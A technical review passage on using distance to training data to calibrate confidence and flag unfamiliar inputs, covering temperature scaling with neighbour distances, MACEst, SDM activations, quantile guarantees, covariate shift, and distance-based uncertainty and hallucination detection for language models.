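Distance was the weakest predictor of mistakes. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that most mistakes on familiar images happen close to the training data, where the network confuses similar classes. Agreement among neighbours partly reflects this confusion. The blend did best in both columns, although it was trained only on mistakes, without any images of unknown classes.

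### Calibration that takes distance into account

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all class scores by one number T chosen on held-out data.

Opposite errors can cancel out in a model's overall calibration error. In an example from *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a model gives every input a confidence of 0.7. It is right on 90% of inputs in dense regions and 50% of those in sparse ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the calibration error is zero, but the confidence is 20 percentage points too low in dense regions and 20 points too high in sparse ones.

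Xiong and colleagues looked for this pattern in 504 ImageNet models by matching images from dense and sparse regions that had similar confidence. The two groups differed significantly in accuracy in more than 80% of the models, and temperature scaling barely helped. Their remedy estimates the probability of a correct prediction from confidence p and proximity D, which is e raised to the power of minus the average distance to ten neighbours:

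P(right | p, D) = f(p, D | right) · P(right) / f(p, D)

Here f is a density over only two numbers, so it needs far less data than a density over hundreds of features. *DBCal* (2022) had similarly compared the density of correct predictions with that of all predictions, and reported a calibration error of just over 2% on image segmentation.

Another approach gives each input its own temperature. In Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, the temperature is

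S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

where s₁ to s_L are the k-NN distances at each layer of the network. The researchers fit the weights on held-out ID data and keep w₁ to w_L positive, so that distance can only lower confidence. With a single layer, w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 1, class scores of 3 for cat and 1 for dog give a confidence of 0.88 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.73 at 1.2. The predicted label stays the same.

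In tests on clean and increasingly corrupted images, adding distance to temperature scaling lowered the average calibration error for each of the twelve networks, but the size of the reduction varied widely.

| Network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 23.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 10.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
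| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

On ViT-B, distance only undid the harm from temperature scaling. The formula also limits how far distance can lower confidence. Tomani and colleagues normalise the features, so no distance can exceed 2, and in the one-layer example S can't exceed 2.8. An input whose top logit leads by 14 would keep a confidence of 0.993 however unfamiliar it was. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to 3D object detection, adjusting several standard calibrators with an estimated log density instead of a distance.

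*MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) estimates probabilities without starting from the classifier's confidence. For each class, it adds a weighted error rate among nearby labelled examples to a weighted average distance to those examples, then converts the totals into probabilities. Far from all the data, the distance term dominates for every class, so the probabilities become more even across classes.

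In a test of MACEst, a trained classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, as more and more noise was added to its inputs. The average confidence from four standard calibrators never fell much below 50%, while MACEst's followed accuracy much more closely. Without added noise, no method was best on every dataset. On a set of EEG recordings, MACEst's average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.042, against 0.065 to 0.068 for the others. On census records, its calibration error was 4.5%, compared with 2.2% for the best other method.

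### Deciding when a measurement needs a person

In chemistry, a model's applicability domain is the range of compounds for which its predictions are reliable, and distance to the training compounds is one way to set the boundary. Models that predict numbers need such a boundary as much as classifiers do. The conversion from distance is similar, except that one fits the size of the error instead of the share of wrong labels.

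In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) studied how error relates to distance from the training data, for use in slaughterhouse automation. Their network compressed three-dimensional scans into short feature vectors and rebuilt the scans from them. The reconstruction error tended to grow with distance to the nearest training scan. A plant could therefore set a distance threshold based on its acceptable error or labelling budget, send scans beyond it to a person, and add them to the training set. The paper plots a clear trend but reports no correlation and no error rate at any threshold. It also measures how well the network rebuilds scans, but a plant needs to know how well a model positions the cutting tool.

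### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) estimators combine a quantile, a vote and the class scores in one formula. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces softmax with this formula in a small layer added to a language model that is otherwise unchanged. The layer compresses the model's internal state to 1,000 numbers and computes new class scores z from them.

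- **Similarity, q,** counts agreeing neighbours in order of distance. Starting from the nearest training example, it counts examples that the model labels correctly and that share the new input's predicted label, and stops at the first that fails either test. If the first three neighbours pass and the fourth fails, q is 3, even if the next hundred would pass.
- **Distance, d,** is a quantile computed separately for each true class:

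  d = min over classes c of [1 − F_c(r)]

Here r is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example, and F_c(r) is the share of held-out examples of class c, excluding those with q = 0, that lie within r of their nearest training example. If 30% of held-out cats and 50% of held-out dogs lie farther from the training data than the new input does, d is 0.3.
- **Magnitude** is the class score z, as in softmax.

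The probability of class i is then

SDM(z)_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

Setting q = e − 2 and d = 1 gives ordinary softmax. The table applies the formula to class scores of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, for which softmax gives cat a probability of 0.88.

| q | d | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| any | 0 | 0.50 |

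An input farther away than every held-out example has d = 0, so the method gives all classes equal probability regardless of the class scores. This removes the ceiling in Tomani and colleagues' formula. During training, the method recalculates q and d after every pass through the data, so the layer learns features in which both are useful.

A final step decides which predictions to accept. It first shrinks q when the probability p of the predicted class is low:

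q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p)

The method then uses the held-out data to find the smallest cut-off on q′ above which at least 95% of the examples in each class have a probability of 0.95 or more for their true class. It accepts a new prediction only if q′ reaches this cut-off and the probability reaches a threshold for the predicted class. For one model's movie-review classifier the cut-off was 52.2, so every accepted review had at least 53 agreeing neighbours in a row. If no cut-off meets the 95% requirement, the method rejects every prediction.

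Schmaltz used two tasks. The first was to judge whether movie reviews were positive, with 1,583 familiar test reviews and 4,750 social media posts as OOD inputs. The second was to judge whether statements were true. The training statements came from templates, and the 245 test statements came from a language model. The table gives results for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of predictions accepted, then the share of accepted predictions that were right, for which the target was 95%.

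| Method | Reviews | Posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original model | 98%, 93% right | 96%, 78% right | 97%, 84% right |
| Temperature scaling, original model | 90%, 95% right | 79%, 84% right | 76%, 88% right |
| Temperature scaling, added layer | 83%, 99% right | 7%, 87% right | 36%, 88% right |
| Bayesian last layer | 82%, 99% right | 7%, 94% right | 38%, 88% right |
| SDM | 68%, 99% right | 1%, 100% right | 12%, 100% right |

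SDM was the only method to reach the target on all three sets, though it accepted very few posts and statements. Some of these rejections come from adding any trained layer, since temperature scaling on an ordinary added layer also rejected 93% of the posts. The results for the larger Mixtral 8x7B isolate the effect of q and d because they compare different formulas on the same SDM-trained layer.

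| Formula | Reviews | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98%, 97% right | 91%, 80% right |
| Softmax with scores multiplied by d | 77%, 99% right | 2%, 98% right |
| SDM probability of at least 0.95 | 90%, 98% right | 8%, 97% right |
| Full SDM with cut-off on q′ | 74%, 99% right | 1–2%, 95% right |

The method's caution on unfamiliar posts comes mostly from distance. Adding similarity lets it accept more inputs on both sets with hardly any loss of accuracy. But the same Mixtral layer labelled 77% of all the posts correctly, so most of the rejected predictions were right. On the statements, full SDM with Mixtral found no cut-off that met the 95% target and rejected all 245.

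An earlier paper by the same researcher, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025), uses the same formula in a more ambitious design, a language model that checks its own outputs. It also reports labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of language models.

### What held-out data can guarantee

Setting the distance threshold at a quantile guarantees how often familiar inputs are flagged, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Suppose we have 99 held-out familiar inputs and one new familiar input. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new input's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A threshold at the 95th smallest held-out distance therefore has a 5% chance of flagging the new input. The 5% is an average over all familiar inputs and may not hold within each class, so SDM sets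 a separate threshold for each class.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many OOD inputs pass. A guarantee about accuracy also needs enough labels. SDM accepted about 29 statements and all were right, but a method with a true accuracy of 90% would get them all right about one time in twenty.

Schmaltz allows for small samples by putting a band around d, of width ε on each side:

ε = √(ln(2/(1 − α)) / 2n)

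For α = 0.95, ε is 0.04 with 1,000 held-out examples and 0.14 with 100. Here n is the number of held-out examples whose q′ is no higher than the new input's, so inputs with few agreeing neighbours get wider bands.

None of this holds when the distribution shifts, because the new input is no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) points out that calibration depends on the data as well as the classifier. Suppose a model is right on 95% of near inputs and 60% of far ones, and 80% of inputs are near. Its accuracy is 88%. If the shift leaves only 20% of inputs near, accuracy falls to 67%, and a reported confidence of 88% is 21 points too high.

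A confidence that depends on distance stays accurate under this shift, since 95% and 60% are still correct for each group. It fails if accuracy changes within a group. If the far inputs are aeroplanes instead of unusual dogs, for example, the model gets none of them right, and held-out photographs of cats and dogs would not reveal this. Schmaltz likewise argues that SDM tolerates changes in how many inputs fall in each region, but accepts that no method can stay calibrated under every shift.

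If unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are available, another option is to reweight the held-out cases to match them. In the example, far cases would count four times as much and near cases a quarter as much. This works but reduces precision, because 1,000 weighted cases are then only as informative as about 310 unweighted ones. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) derives the general result that calibration transfers less reliably as the weights vary more. Reweighting can't help with inputs unlike any held-out case, since there are no similar cases to reweight. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) increases the overlap between the distributions by computing weights from features that look similar in both, but according to the paper, this never removes the difference entirely and doesn't guarantee calibration.

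### Which text should a language model's output be close to?

Measuring distance to web-scale training data is impractical, so researchers have to choose a reference set for a language model. The choice is easy for a fine-tuned model, because its fine-tuning data can serve as the reference set. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied one model that summarised BBC articles and another that translated English into French. They averaged the feature vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, separately for inputs and outputs. They then measured Mahalanobis distance to the training texts, and relative distance with general web text as the background.

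The obvious alternative is perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model that generated it. The table gives AUROC for telling familiar texts from new ones.

| New texts | Perplexity | Input distance | Relative input distance | Relative output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
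| Translation: medical texts | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Translation: legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

For three of the four sets, including the news articles, new texts had lower perplexity than texts of the training kind, which made them look more familiar. On CNN articles, the model often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. None of the distances worked for detecting the legal texts, possibly because those texts share so much vocabulary with the training data. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was a reasonable guide to which outputs to trust on familiar inputs, but combining it with distance worked much better once the inputs had shifted.

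Averaging over a whole text can hide a single mistake. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens whose vectors vary independently along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1. If one wrong token deviates by 10, the average vector moves by 0.2, which is only 1.4 times its standard deviation. If we instead compute a squared distance for each token before averaging, the average rises by about 2, or ten times its standard deviation.

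Early results for distance were consistent with this, but weak. In *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Niehues and Pham (2019) looked for faulty translations among 1,177 sentences, about 40% of which contained errors. Measuring distance for each token mostly worked better than measuring it for the sentence average, but the model's own output probability worked better than both. The 10% of sentences with the lowest probability contained 17.7% of all the faulty ones, compared with 10% for random selection and 25% for perfect selection. *Rainproof* (2022) gives another reason for weak results: the features of text generators form several clusters, which a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean can't represent.

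Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure distance for each token and also change the reference set. A model may perform badly even on text it trained on, so they collect its answers to a set of questions and keep those that a quality measure rates as correct. The tokens of these answers form the reference set. For a new answer, they compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer, average the distances over the answer, and reduce the results to ten numbers. A linear regression predicts the answer's quality from these numbers and, optionally, the probability of the whole answer.

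They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets covering summarization, question answering and mathematics. They report substantial improvements over existing methods, whereas earlier distance scores for whole answers had done worse than trivial baselines. But this score measures resemblance to correct answers and needs labelled answers, so it is closer to the blended error predictors than to OOD detection.

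When a model answers from documents supplied in its prompt, distance can be measured from the prompt. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, compared the model's internal states for the prompt with those for its response. Across five datasets and three models, responses with invented content lay farther from the prompt than responses supported by the documents. This tests faithfulness to the documents, so a response that repeats an error in them would still be close to the prompt.

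*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids a reference set by treating each next token as a choice among classes. One of its scores measures how far the features lie from the boundary between the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. It uses a formula to replace the training average that the original detector needed. In Schmaltz's terms, this score is closer to magnitude than to distance, so it would not flag a confidently wrong prediction whose features lie far from any boundary.
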